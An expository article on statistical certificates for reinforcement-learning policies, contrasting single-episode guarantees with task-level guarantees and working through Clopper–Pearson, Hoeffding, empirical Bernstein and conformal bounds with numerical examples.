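# Single-episode and task-level performance guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies

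## Tasks, episodes and what a performance certificate states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, or agent, to act. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a fixed rule that chooses actions from what the agent observes. Engineers often want to run a policy in settings that were not part of its training, for example to control a robot arm handling new objects or a car in new weather. They may first want a performance guarantee, or certificate, which is a statistical statement, computed from test runs, about how well the policy will do in an untested setting. An episodic guarantee bounds the chance that a single run in a new setting goes well, while a task-level guarantee bounds the chance that the policy's expected performance in a new setting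 is high enough.

The difference matters even when two policies both succeed in 90% of their runs. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time in every setting, while policy B always succeeds in 90% of settings and always fails in the rest. Both are "90% reliable", so a buyer can't tell from that figure which kind of policy they are getting. A buyer of policy A should expect one failure in ten attempts, and trying again will usually work. A buyer who uses policy B in one setting has a 90% chance of never seeing a failure and a 10% chance of seeing only failures, however many times they try.

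Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about AI agents in general: a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They propose measuring consistency separately, by averaging $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in a task. With enough runs, policy A would score 0.64 and policy B a perfect 1. That ranking is correct if one wants to know whether a rerun will give the same result, but policy B still fails every time for a buyer whose task is in the failing tenth.

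### Policies, tasks and episodes

A task, written $M$, is one complete environment. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) models each task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a time limit and a discount on later rewards. The tested tasks and the future ones are drawn independently from the same unknown task distribution, $D$. A tester only needs to be able to sample from $D$.

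An episode (also called a rollout or trajectory) is one run of the policy in one task. The tester gives each run an episode score $G$, which is either the total reward or 1 for success and 0 for failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies whose internals the vendor keeps secret, counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. If the two were counted separately, a policy could get a perfect safety record by ending every episode immediately. When episodes have no fixed end, the tester sees only their beginning. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require a score that later steps cannot lower, so that the score of the beginning is never higher than the score of the whole episode.

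Task performance, $J$, is the policy's expected episode score in one task. If episodes are scored as success or failure, $J$ is the task's success rate. The tester can observe $G$ after a run but can never observe $J$, because it is an average over all possible runs. Ten runs in a task give an estimate of $J$, and two tasks with the same $J$ will often give different estimates.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate these terms with a small grid world. The agent starts in the leftmost cell and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the rightmost one. At every step it may slip, with probability $p$, and a slip ends the episode. The best policy is to move right every time, and it needs five safe steps, so

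$$J=(1-p)^5 .$$

In this example $p$ is the slip probability; elsewhere it is a task's success rate. Each value of $p$ is a different task. A slip probability of 1% gives a success rate of 95.1%, 5% gives 77.4%, and 20% gives 32.8%.

The agent in this world can behave much like either policy from the opening, depending on the slip probabilities. If every task has a slip probability of 2.1%, the agent behaves like policy A and succeeds about 90% of the time in every task. If nine tasks in ten have no slipping and the tenth has a slip probability of 60%, it behaves almost exactly like policy B, with a 1% success rate in the tasks where it slips. The agent follows the same rule, "move right", in both cases. The spread of success rates therefore depends on both the policy and the task distribution, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) also observe in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating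 Agent Reliability*.

Deciding what belongs to the task and what counts as chance within an episode takes some judgement. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) put everything random into the environment in their main analysis, including the starting position and disturbances such as gusts of wind. A given policy then always produces the same run in a given environment, so its task performance equals its episode score. If the score is success or failure, every policy looks like policy B. This choice is legitimate, but it removes the distinction between the two guarantees. A sensible rule is to assign to the task whatever stays fixed while the deployed policy runs repeatedly, such as the building or the robot's worn joint, and to the episode whatever changes from run to run.

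### Three quantities a certificate can concern

With these terms, "the policy will do well on something new" can mean that one future episode scores at least some threshold $t$. It can mean that one future task has task performance of at least some threshold $B$. Or it can mean that average performance over all tasks is high. The corresponding quantities are

$$\Pr(G\ge t),\qquad S(B)=\Pr(J\ge B),\qquad \mathbb{E}[J].$$

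$\Pr(G\ge t)$ is a probability over both the draw of a task and the run on that task. The safety level $S(B)$ is a probability over the draw of the task alone, so it is the share of the task distribution on which the policy performs well enough. The values for the two opening policies are as follows.

| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one episode in a new task succeeds | 90% | 90% |
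| Average success rate over all tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Share of tasks with a success rate of at least 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Share of tasks with a success rate of at least 95% | 0% | 90% |

Only the safety level distinguishes the policies, and how it ranks them depends on the threshold. A customer who needs 80% in each task should prefer policy A, but a customer who needs 95% can't use it in any task.

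The top two rows agree because the score is success or failure, so the chance of success in a random task equals the average of the success rates. With graded scores, the average doesn't determine the chance of reaching a given score in the next episode. A policy that scores 1,000 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the others averages 600 but has only a 60% chance of scoring at least 600 in the next episode, while a policy that scores 600 every time is certain to reach it.

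Robotics researchers have often certified average performance across environments. Majumdar and colleagues trained an obstacle-avoidance policy on 1,000 simulated environments and derived a guaranteed expected collision-free rate of 87.9% on new ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to compute an interval for mean performance over a distribution of environments. These results are useful for comparing policies or planning a large fleet, where good and bad tasks average out. But they give little information about any particular task, and a policy can meet a requirement on average while falling short of it in most tasks. Suppose the grid world has no slipping in 40% of tasks and a slip probability of 6% in the other 60%. The success rates are 100% and 73.4%,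 and the average is 84%. The policy meets a requirement of "at least 80% on average", even though its success rate is below 80% in six tasks out of ten. Milletarì and Kundu give a starker example, in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time in three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time in the remaining quarter. The mean of 35% is 15 percentage points above the success rate in the first group and 45 points below the rate in the second.

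Real agents do vary this much. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measured office-software agents on recurring types of work, with ten different instances of each type. Here, a type is a task and an instance is an episode with its own starting conditions. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 78.7% but completed all ten instances of only 40.6% of the types. The paper treats this as a sign of unreliability, which it is, but it is also evidence that the failures are concentrated in certain types. If every type had the same 78.7% success rate and instances were independent, the agent would have completed all ten only about 9% of the time ($0.787^{10}$). In every category that required reading or computing a displayed value, no type had ten successes. This agent is somewhere between policy A and policy B, which could not be determined from its average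 alone.

### Confidence

Because a tester can run only finitely many episodes, a certificate states a lower bound on the success rate and a confidence level, rather than the exact rate. For example, if a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 independent episodes in one task, the tester can claim a success rate of at least 83.6% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test rather than the policy. If the tester repeated the whole test many times with fresh episodes, the bound would vary, but in at least 95% of the repetitions it would lie at or below the true success rate, which is fixed. The confidence level is written $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability, over the test data, that the method yields a false bound.

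A weak enough bound can therefore hold at any confidence level. Badithela and colleagues give the example of the interval from 0 to 1, which always satisfies their requirement because it always contains the mean, but provides little insight. GS and colleagues choose the reliability threshold and the confidence level separately. The threshold is how much failure the operator will tolerate, for example 5% of episodes, and the confidence level controls the risk that an unlucky sample misleads the tester. They accept a policy only if the upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than the threshold. Raising the confidence level makes this bound more cautious, so fewer policies pass, but it doesn't make the policy being tested any safer.

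A task-level guarantee contains one more number than a single-episode guarantee. For example, "With 99% confidence, at least 95% of tasks have a success rate of at least 80%" has a threshold on task performance (80%), a lower bound on the share of tasks that reach it (95%) and the confidence in that bound (99%).

### Three lower bounds

Three standard formulas compute a lower bound $L$ from the test scores of $m$ episodes. When all the episodes come from one task, $L$ is a per-task lower bound on $J$. Schnitzer and colleagues write $\beta$ instead of $\delta$ for the chance that this bound is false.

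The Clopper–Pearson bound is for successes and failures. After $s$ successes, with $s$ at least 1, $L$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=s}^{m}\binom{m}{j}L^{j}(1-L)^{m-j}=\delta .$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $s$ or more successes if the true success rate were $L$. At any lower rate, a result at least this good would have probability below $\delta$, so the method rules those rates out. Software usually computes $L$ as the $\delta$-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $s$ and $m-s+1$. With no successes, $L$ is 0. If every episode succeeds, the equation reduces to $L=\delta^{1/m}$, so twenty successes in twenty episodes give $L=86.1\%$ at 95% confidence. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2% for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. Both bounds are low for a perfect result, and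 Badithela and colleagues put the usual size of a robot evaluation at only 20 to 40 trials.

The usual textbook method treats the observed success rate as normally distributed. Here it would give an interval of zero width at 100%, which is why GS and colleagues reject it. For success rates near 0 and 1, where safety claims are made, the textbook method's actual confidence can fall well below the stated level, while that of the Clopper–Pearson method never does.

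Hoeffding's bound is for scores in a known range from $a$ to $b$. With $\bar G$ for the average score,

$$L=\bar G-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The bound requires only the range of the scores, so its margin must be wide enough for the worst case, in which scores fall only at the two extremes. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that takes advantage of scores that vary little. With $\hat V$ for the sample variance, and rescaled to the range from $a$ to $b$, it is

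$$L=\bar G-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}-\frac{7(b-a)\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)} .$$

The last term is outside the square root, so it remains even if all the scores are equal. The logarithm contains a 2 because the proof now splits $\delta$ between two possible failures, one in the estimate of the variance and one in the estimate of the mean, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains.

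For a policy that succeeds in 90% of its test episodes, at 95% confidence, the formulas give these lower bounds on the success rate:

| Test result | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 successes in 100 | 83.6% | 77.8% | 73.1% |
| 900 successes in 1,000 | 88.3% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

Clopper–Pearson, which is designed for this kind of data, gives the tightest bound in both rows. The empirical Bernstein bound does badly with 100 episodes because its last term lowers it by 8.7 percentage points. With 1,000 episodes that term almost disappears. The empirical Bernstein bound is more useful with graded scores. For 1,000 episodes with total rewards between 0 and 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50, Hoeffding's bound lies 38.7 points below the average reward, while the empirical Bernstein bound lies only 12.9 points below it. Schnitzer and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson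 for their success-or-failure tasks and empirical Bernstein for two simulated walking and running robots with rewards in the same range.

All of these bounds assume that the episodes are independent, and Clopper–Pearson also assumes that every episode has the same probability of success. Within one task, a tester can meet both conditions by resetting the environment properly, as GS and colleagues do by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. These conditions are harder to meet in physical tests. *Physical AI* warns that results from a real robot may be correlated if trials share a setup or an operator, or run back to back.

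The other two bounds, Hoeffding's original theorem and Maurer and Pontil's bound, require independence but not identical distributions. When the distributions differ, they bound the average of the expected scores of the episodes actually run. If a tester picks 50 tasks by hand and runs one episode in each, the result is a valid bound on average performance over those 50 tasks. It does not extend to new tasks, because the tester did not draw the 50 from $D$.

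Finally, suppose a tester draws one task at random and runs policy B in it 100 times. Nine times out of ten, the task is one in which B always succeeds, so all 100 episodes succeed and Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of 97.0% at 95% confidence. This bound is correct for the drawn task, where the success rate is 100%, but false for an episode in a new task, where the chance of success is 90%. A tester who applies it to new tasks will be wrong in nine tests out of ten while claiming to be wrong in at most one out of twenty. The 100 episodes are independent once the task is fixed, but they sample the task distribution only once.

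## Guaranteeing the outcome of one future episode

An episodic guarantee states that one episode in a newly drawn task scores at least $t$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$\Pr_{M\sim D,\ \text{episode in }M}(G\ge t)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend this form for one-shot uses such as medical decisions. They write $\delta$ where this formula has $\alpha$, although elsewhere in the same paper $\delta$ is the chance that the test data mislead the tester. The two numbers are easy to confuse because both are often 1% or 5%. $\alpha$ is the share of future episodes that may score below $t$, so a smaller $\alpha$ describes a more reliable policy, while a smaller $\delta$ only makes the test more cautious. A complete claim needs both:

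$$\Pr_{\text{test data}}\Big[\Pr_{M\sim D,\ \text{episode in }M}(G\ge t)\ge 1-\alpha\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

For example, "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of episodes in new tasks succeed" has $\delta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$.

### One draw per task

The tester fixes the policy, draws $n$ tasks that played no part in training, runs one episode in each and records the scores. Each pair of a task and an episode is a draw from the same joint distribution, and the next user's pair will be another. The tester observes the score of every pair, so the only uncertainty comes from having $n$ pairs rather than infinitely many. The calculation does not use the policy's success rate in any particular task.

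The steps within an episode depend on one another, since a robot that drifts left at one step is further left at the next. As Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, this does not invalidate the guarantee, because each episode is reduced to one score and the scores from separately drawn environments are independent. A second episode in the same task would not be another independent draw, so the method is difficult to use when new tasks are hard to obtain.

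This test does not distinguish policy A from policy B. If either policy succeeds in 90 of 100 fresh tasks, the earlier bound of 83.6% applies to its next episode in a new task.

### Successes and failures

When episodes either succeed or fail, $t$ is 1 and the tester needs a lower bound on one success rate. Suppose the requirement is 99% success with 95% confidence. A policy with a true success rate of 99% has a $0.99^n$ chance of succeeding $n$ times in a row. By the Clopper–Pearson formula for tests with no failures, the tester needs the smallest $n$ that makes this chance at most 5%. The chance is just above 5% at $n = 298$ and 4.95% at $n = 299$, so 299 successes in 299 tasks are enough to meet the requirement.

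A tester can also plan for one or two failures by testing on more tasks. The numbers of tasks needed for 95% confidence are as follows.

| Required success rate | No failures allowed | One failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

With no failures allowed, the number of tasks required is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/\alpha$, or about $3/\alpha$ at 95% confidence. It therefore grows much faster with the required reliability than with the confidence. Cutting the tolerated failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many tasks, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% in a test for 99% success increases the number only from 299 to 459.

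Allowing one failure is often worth the extra tasks, because even a good policy may fail a test that requires a perfect record. A policy with a true success rate of 99.9%, which fails a tenth as often as the requirement permits, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. It has a 92% chance of passing the longer test, which allows at most one failure in 473 tasks.

The tester must choose between the two plans beforehand. Suppose someone plans for 299 tasks, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473. A policy with a success rate of exactly 99% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn that running episodes until enough good outcomes appear invalidates such bounds. They recommend that testers write down the number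 of episodes and the rule for choosing starting conditions before collecting data. Testers who want to stop once they have enough evidence can use confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often they check the results.

### Graded scores

If the score is a number such as total reward, the customer can name either a threshold or a tolerated failure share $\alpha$. If the threshold is 600 points, for example, the tester counts each episode that reaches 600 as a success and the rest as failures, then applies the previous method. If the customer names $\alpha$ instead, the tester sorts the scores and uses one of the lowest as $t$, the highest threshold that the data support.

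If the five lowest scores from 99 tasks are 310, 420, 455, 470 and 480, two defensible rules give different thresholds at $\alpha=0.05$.

One rule uses the fifth-lowest test score, 480. The next user's episode and the 99 test episodes are 100 draws from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, leaving ties aside. It falls below the fifth-lowest test score only if it takes one of the bottom five places, which has probability 5/100. In general, the new score falls below the $k$-th lowest of $n$ test scores with probability $k/(n+1)$.

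This argument gives a marginal guarantee, meaning that the 5% is an average over everything random, including the 99 test episodes and the threshold of 480. If a tester repeated the procedure many times, each time with 99 new tasks, a new threshold and one new user, about 5% of the users would fall short. The tester in the example has done it only once and may have drawn 99 episodes that went unusually well, in which case a new user's chance of falling short of 480 could be higher than 5%.

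To find how often that happens, consider the worst 5% of all the episodes that the policy could produce. The fifth-lowest test score is a safe threshold if at least five of the 99 test episodes came from this worst 5%, because then at most 5% of future episodes can score below it. On average, 4.95 of them do. But the number varies, and in 44.5% of tests it is four or fewer, so that the threshold is too high. The second-lowest score is safe if only two test episodes came from the worst 5%, which happens in 96.1% of tests. The number of such episodes follows a binomial distribution, so the chance that the $k$-th lowest score is too high is

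$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The tester chooses the largest $k$ for which this sum is at most $\delta$. For 99 tasks the results are as follows.

| Threshold | Average share of future episodes reaching it | Chance that fewer than 95% reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 99% | 0.6% |
| Second-lowest | 98% | 3.9% |
| Third-lowest | 97% | 12.2% |
| Fourth-lowest | 96% | 26.5% |
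| Fifth-lowest | 95% | 44.5% |

For 95% confidence, the tester must therefore use the second-lowest score, which lowers the threshold from 480 to 420. Ties between scores can only make both rules more cautious. Success-or-failure testing is a special case. When all 299 episodes succeed, the lowest score is 1, and the formula with $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$ gives the same 4.95% as before.

Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces the confidence-level rule to work that Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Statisticians call the result a tolerance region. Hulsman also shows how to convert one kind of guarantee into the other. With any method, 95% confidence that at least 95% of episodes reach the threshold implies a marginal guarantee of at least 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95). For the second-lowest of 99 scores, the marginal guarantee is 98%, because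 even when a test yields a threshold that fewer than 95% of episodes reach, the shortfall is usually small.

### What marginal validity leaves out

The fifth-lowest rule is an instance of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s. Split conformal prediction, the version that suits policy testing, trains a model on one set of data and uses the ranks of scores on fresh data to set a threshold for the next case. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. Its marginal guarantee doesn't require the scores to be independent, but they must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable.

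Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, under this guarantee, an unusual batch of data could still lead to a threshold that fails for nearly all future cases, as long as such batches are rare enough for the average to hold. For independent scores, they give the exact distribution, across tests, of the share of future episodes that fall below the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores. It is a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, and its mean, $k/(n+1)$, is the marginal guarantee. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest of 99 scores, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. In about 2.5% of tests, more than 10% of future episodes fall below the threshold.

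A larger sample reduces how far the true share of failures exceeds 5%, but not how often. With 999 tasks, the marginal rule uses the 50th-lowest score, and the standard deviation of the true share of failures shrinks to 0.7 percentage points. That share still exceeds 5% in about 48% of tests, because the rule achieves 5% only on average. The extra data do bring the score guaranteed by the 95% rule closer to the marginal rule's, since the 95% rule can now use the 39th-lowest score.

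Simple formulas for the risk of a bad test can be very loose. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vovk with a 2012 bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' version, the chance that coverage falls short by $\Delta$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$. For 99 tasks and a shortfall of 5 percentage points, this bound is 61%, while the beta distribution gives 2.5%. Since the exact calculation takes one line of code, testers with independent scores have little reason to use the formula. The beta distribution is also a useful baseline when the scores are not independent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) measures the effect of dependence by how far the actual distribution of coverage is from the beta distribution.

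Marginal validity is especially easy to misread when the scores are successes and failures. Suppose a tester runs a policy in 99 tasks and uses the lowest score as the threshold $t$, which is marginally valid at 99%. If every episode succeeds, $t$ is 1. If any episode fails, $t$ is 0 and the guarantee is trivially true. A policy with a true success rate of 98% succeeds in all 99 tasks in 13.5% of tests, and after each of those tests the next episode fails with probability 2%, twice the nominal 1%. The marginal guarantee still holds because the probability that the next score falls below $t$, averaged over all tests, including the trivial cases, is only 0.27%. A tester who sees 99 successes in 99 tasks therefore can't use the guarantee to claim that the next episode will succeed with probability 99%. At 95% confidence, the result supports only the claim that the success rate is at least 97.0%.

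Farid and colleagues encountered this problem in robotics in 2022. They wanted to build failure predictors, which monitor a robot's camera images and raise an alarm before the policy fails, and they compared two ways of guaranteeing the predictors' error rates on a toy problem. The true state in this problem is an observation plus hidden noise, both uniform between −1 and 1, and a failure occurs when the sum reaches a known limit. They built many conformal predictors, each from its own training set, with a target error rate of at most 5%. The average error met the target, but error rates varied so much between predictors that many missed it, and a designer with only one training set could not have known whether theirs did.

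Their own method instead used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a randomly chosen predictor with a stated confidence over the training data. In simulated drone flights among randomly placed obstacles, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 12.8%, and the measured rate was 10.1%. This took 10,000 environments to train a first version of the predictor and another 10,000 to compute the bound. Farid and colleagues concede that conformal prediction needs less data, because its margin shrinks as $1/N$ for $N$ environments, while that of PAC-Bayes bounds shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. They judged that a high-confidence version of conformal prediction would take too much computation except in very simple settings. That objection doesn't apply to the scores of a fixed policy, since the tester only has to pick a lower rank, as Hulsman's formula shows.

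The marginal rule can still be useful because it needs only 19 tasks to give any threshold for $\alpha=0.05$, while the 95% confidence rule needs 59. An organisation that certifies hundreds of policies, each with its own test data, could reasonably accept the marginal rule if it cares about the total number of failures, because lucky and unlucky tests average out. A buyer with one policy and one test report should ask for a confidence level, since they have no other tests to average over.

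Neither rule's guarantee applies to a particular group of tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the thresholds can fail systematically in one part of the population and be too cautious in another. If policy B's failing tasks are all night scenes, a 90% guarantee can be correct overall and still not hold for a user who runs the policy at night. Hulsman notes that, for numerical outcomes, no method with finite prediction sets can provide a guarantee for every possible set of known conditions without further assumptions.

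### Bounds on the whole distribution of scores

The rank rule certifies one threshold. A tester who looks at the data and then chooses the more impressive of two claims, such as "95% of episodes score at least 420" and "80% score at least 700", invalidates the confidence level unless the bounds for all thresholds hold simultaneously.

Vincent and colleagues provide such a bound. Let $F_n(x)$ be the observed share of episodes that score $x$ or less, and $F(x)$ the true share. They find the smallest margin $\varepsilon$ for which

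$$F(x)\le F_n(x)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x$$

holds with the chosen confidence, whatever the score distribution. The better-known Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a slightly wider margin, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. From the upper bound on $F$ the tester can read off a pessimistic value for the average score, for any percentile and for the average of the worst few per cent, and all of these hold together.

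Compared with the rule for a single threshold, the band loses the most precision in the lower tail, where testers make safety claims. With 99 tasks and 95% confidence, the band's margin is about 12 percentage points, so it guarantees only that at most 12% of future episodes will score below the lowest test score. The single-threshold rule lowers that limit to 3.0%. To say anything useful about the worst 5% of episodes, a tester needs roughly 600 tasks with the band but 59 with the single-threshold rule. The band suits a tester who wants to study the whole range of outcomes, but the rank rule is better for one who knows in advance which percentile matters.

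When each episode is scored as a success or failure, Vincent and colleagues use a refinement of the Clopper–Pearson bound. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before solving for the bound, which makes the confidence exactly 95% rather than at least 95%. The resulting lower bound is never below Clopper–Pearson's for the same data, and on average it is as close to the truth as any valid bound can be. But because of the randomness, two testers with identical results will publish different numbers. After twenty successes in twenty episodes, the formula gives a lower bound of 100% one time in twenty, while Clopper–Pearson always gives 86.1%. Clopper–Pearson therefore seems the better choice for a certificate that other people have to trust and check, even though its bound is slightly looser.

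The experiments tested robot policies learned from human demonstrations. In simulation, they varied details such as the colour of a can or a wall and computed 100 bounds for each of five manipulation policies, each bound from 40 episodes. For each policy, between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds held, which fits the nominal 95% reasonably well for so few repetitions. On a real robot, a policy that pours ice from a red cup succeeded in 4 of 50 episodes when another red object was in view, for a lower bound of 3.5%. It succeeded in 38 of 50 when there was no other red object, for a lower bound of 64.1%, so a user who requires a 60% success rate could accept the policy under those conditions. With 50 episodes, this kind of bound can be as much as 12 percentage points below the true success rate on average.

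Each of these tests used one altered environment with varying starting positions, so the bounds apply to further episodes in that environment. To cover the next episode in a new task, a tester would apply the same formulas to one score from each of $n$ fresh tasks.

Sometimes running the new policy is too dangerous, and the only data come from an older one. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues) constructs a band for the new policy's scores from these data. It weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new policy was than the older one to take the same actions. The weights are products over all the steps of an episode, so the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the episode's length. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal prediction to the total reward of episodes that never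 end, with data from the same policy or another. It uses truncated runs and a learned model of the rewards, and its guarantee has to allow for errors in that model. Schnitzer and colleagues need no such model, because they consider only scores that later steps cannot lower.

Robotics researchers have also started to use graded scores to compare policies. *PhAIL* (2026) records how long a robot takes to succeed and plots the share of episodes completed by each point in time. The curve levels off at the share of episodes that ever succeed, and its shape shows how quickly they do. Comparing whole curves separated two pairs of policies with 25 and 30 episodes for each combination of policy and object, whereas the paper's pass/fail test would need 600 to 1,500 to detect a five-point difference in success rates. The paper cautions that the size of this reduction depends on its choice of pass/fail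 test and on the shape of the curves. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also scores partial progress, and it limits the chance of a wrong conclusion about which policy is better. These comparisons need fewer episodes, but the better policy may still be too unreliable to deploy.

### Certificates for the expected score

In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed that a learning algorithm issue a certificate before every episode. The certificate contains an interval for the expected total reward in the next episode and a bound on how far this expectation lies below the best achievable one. Dann and colleagues emphasise that they do not bound the reward the episode will actually produce, which in general nobody can predict accurately because the environment is random.

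The gap can be large. For the earlier policy that scores either 1,000 or 0 and averages 600, a certificate that bounds the average between 590 and 610 would be correct, but no episode would score in that range.

Dann and colleagues issue certificates for a policy that keeps changing as it learns, so that a human can step in when it is not yet good enough. In their medical example, each patient is one episode, and the algorithm sees the patient's background before the episode starts. The certificate concerns the expected outcome for patients with that background, which is the task performance $J$ of a task that the algorithm can identify. With probability $1-\delta$, the certificates for all episodes of the learning process hold together. The method assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards and transition probabilities that depend linearly on the background information. For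 high-stakes uses, Dann and colleagues suggest future work on certificates that reflect the variability of rewards.

The "performance certificate" of GS and colleagues is also a lower bound on an average, taken over episodes, of each performance measure that the customer cares about. Readers can recognize this kind of certificate by looking for an expectation in the certified quantity. Such a certificate does not establish how often a single episode will fall below the bound.

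## Guaranteeing expected performance on a new task

A task-level guarantee is useful to someone who will run the policy many times in one new task and needs its long-run average there to be high enough. The customer names a threshold $B$ for task performance before the test. The tester then looks for a small $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\Pr_{\text{test data}}\big[S(B)\ge 1-\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta ,$$

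where $S(B)=\Pr_{M\sim D}(J\ge B)$ is the safety level. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of tasks that may fall short of $B$. The earlier example of a task-level guarantee had $B=0.8$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$.

If the tester could observe $J$, this would be the same problem as in the previous section. The tester would count how many sampled tasks have $J$ below $B$ and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. In practice, the tester sees only a limited number of tasks and must estimate the policy's performance in each from a limited number of episodes.

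Ignoring the second source of error can produce badly wrong certificates. Suppose a policy has a success rate of 85% in every task, so that no task reaches $B=0.9$ and the true safety level is zero. If the tester runs 20 episodes in each task and treats the observed success rate as the true one, about 40% of tasks will have 18 or more successes and appear to reach 90%. Testing a thousand tasks instead of a hundred would make the tester more confident in this figure without correcting it.

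### A plain certificate

Clopper–Pearson bounds and adding error probabilities are enough for a valid certificate. The tester draws $n$ tasks, runs the policy several times in each, and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute a per-task lower bound for each task, with a chance of at most $\beta$ that the bound is false.
2. Count the tasks whose lower bounds are below $B$, and call this number $k$.
3. Find the $\varepsilon$ that solves

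$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\delta-n\beta .$$

The chance that at least one of the $n$ lower bounds is false is at most $n\beta$. If all of them are true, every task whose bound reaches $B$ has $J\ge B$, so at most $k$ of the sampled tasks have $J<B$. The number of sampled tasks with $J<B$ follows a binomial distribution because the tester drew the tasks independently. The equation gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of all tasks with $J<B$, using the remaining error probability, $\delta-n\beta$. The probability that any of the lower bounds or the Clopper–Pearson bound is false is therefore at most $\delta$.

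Take $n=100$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.00005$. The per-task bounds use up half of $\delta$, which leaves 0.005 for the draw of the tasks. If all 100 lower bounds reach $B$, then $\varepsilon=1-0.005^{1/100}\approx0.052$, so the certified safety level is 94.8%. It falls quickly as more bounds miss the threshold:

| Lower bounds below $B$, out of 100 | Certified safety level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% |
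| 1 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 91.1% |
| 5 | 86.5% |
| 10 | 79.8% |

Running more episodes per task would barely change the figure in the top row. Even if the tester knew every $J$ exactly and could allocate all of $\delta$ to the draw of the tasks, they could certify a safety level of only 95.5% from 100 good tasks, so a higher level requires more tasks.

The split of $\delta$ matters less. A smaller $\beta$ leaves more of $\delta$ for sampling the tasks but makes each task's bound more conservative. With $\beta=0.00001$, the top row would rise to 95.4%, and a task with a perfect record would need 16 more episodes to be certified at 90%.

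A customer may have several requirements, such as a minimum success rate and a minimum average speed. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) combines guarantees by adding their values of $\varepsilon$ and their values of $\delta$, and the same rule applies here. If one certificate allows 3% of tasks to miss the success rate and another allows 2% to miss the speed, each with 99.5% confidence, then with 99% confidence at least 95% of tasks meet both requirements. The rule holds even if the two kinds of failure are not independent.

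### How many episodes each task needs

For success-or-failure scores, the lower bound after $m$ successes in $m$ episodes is $\beta^{1/m}$. The bound reaches $B$ once

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\beta}{\ln B}.$$

With $\beta=0.00005$, certifying a task with no failures therefore takes 94 episodes at $B=0.9$ and 986 at $B=0.99$. For 100 tasks, the totals are 9,400 and 98,600 episodes. To claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of tasks have a success rate of at least 99%, a tester who again splits $\delta$ equally needs 528 tasks with 1,151 episodes each, or about 608,000 episodes without a failure.

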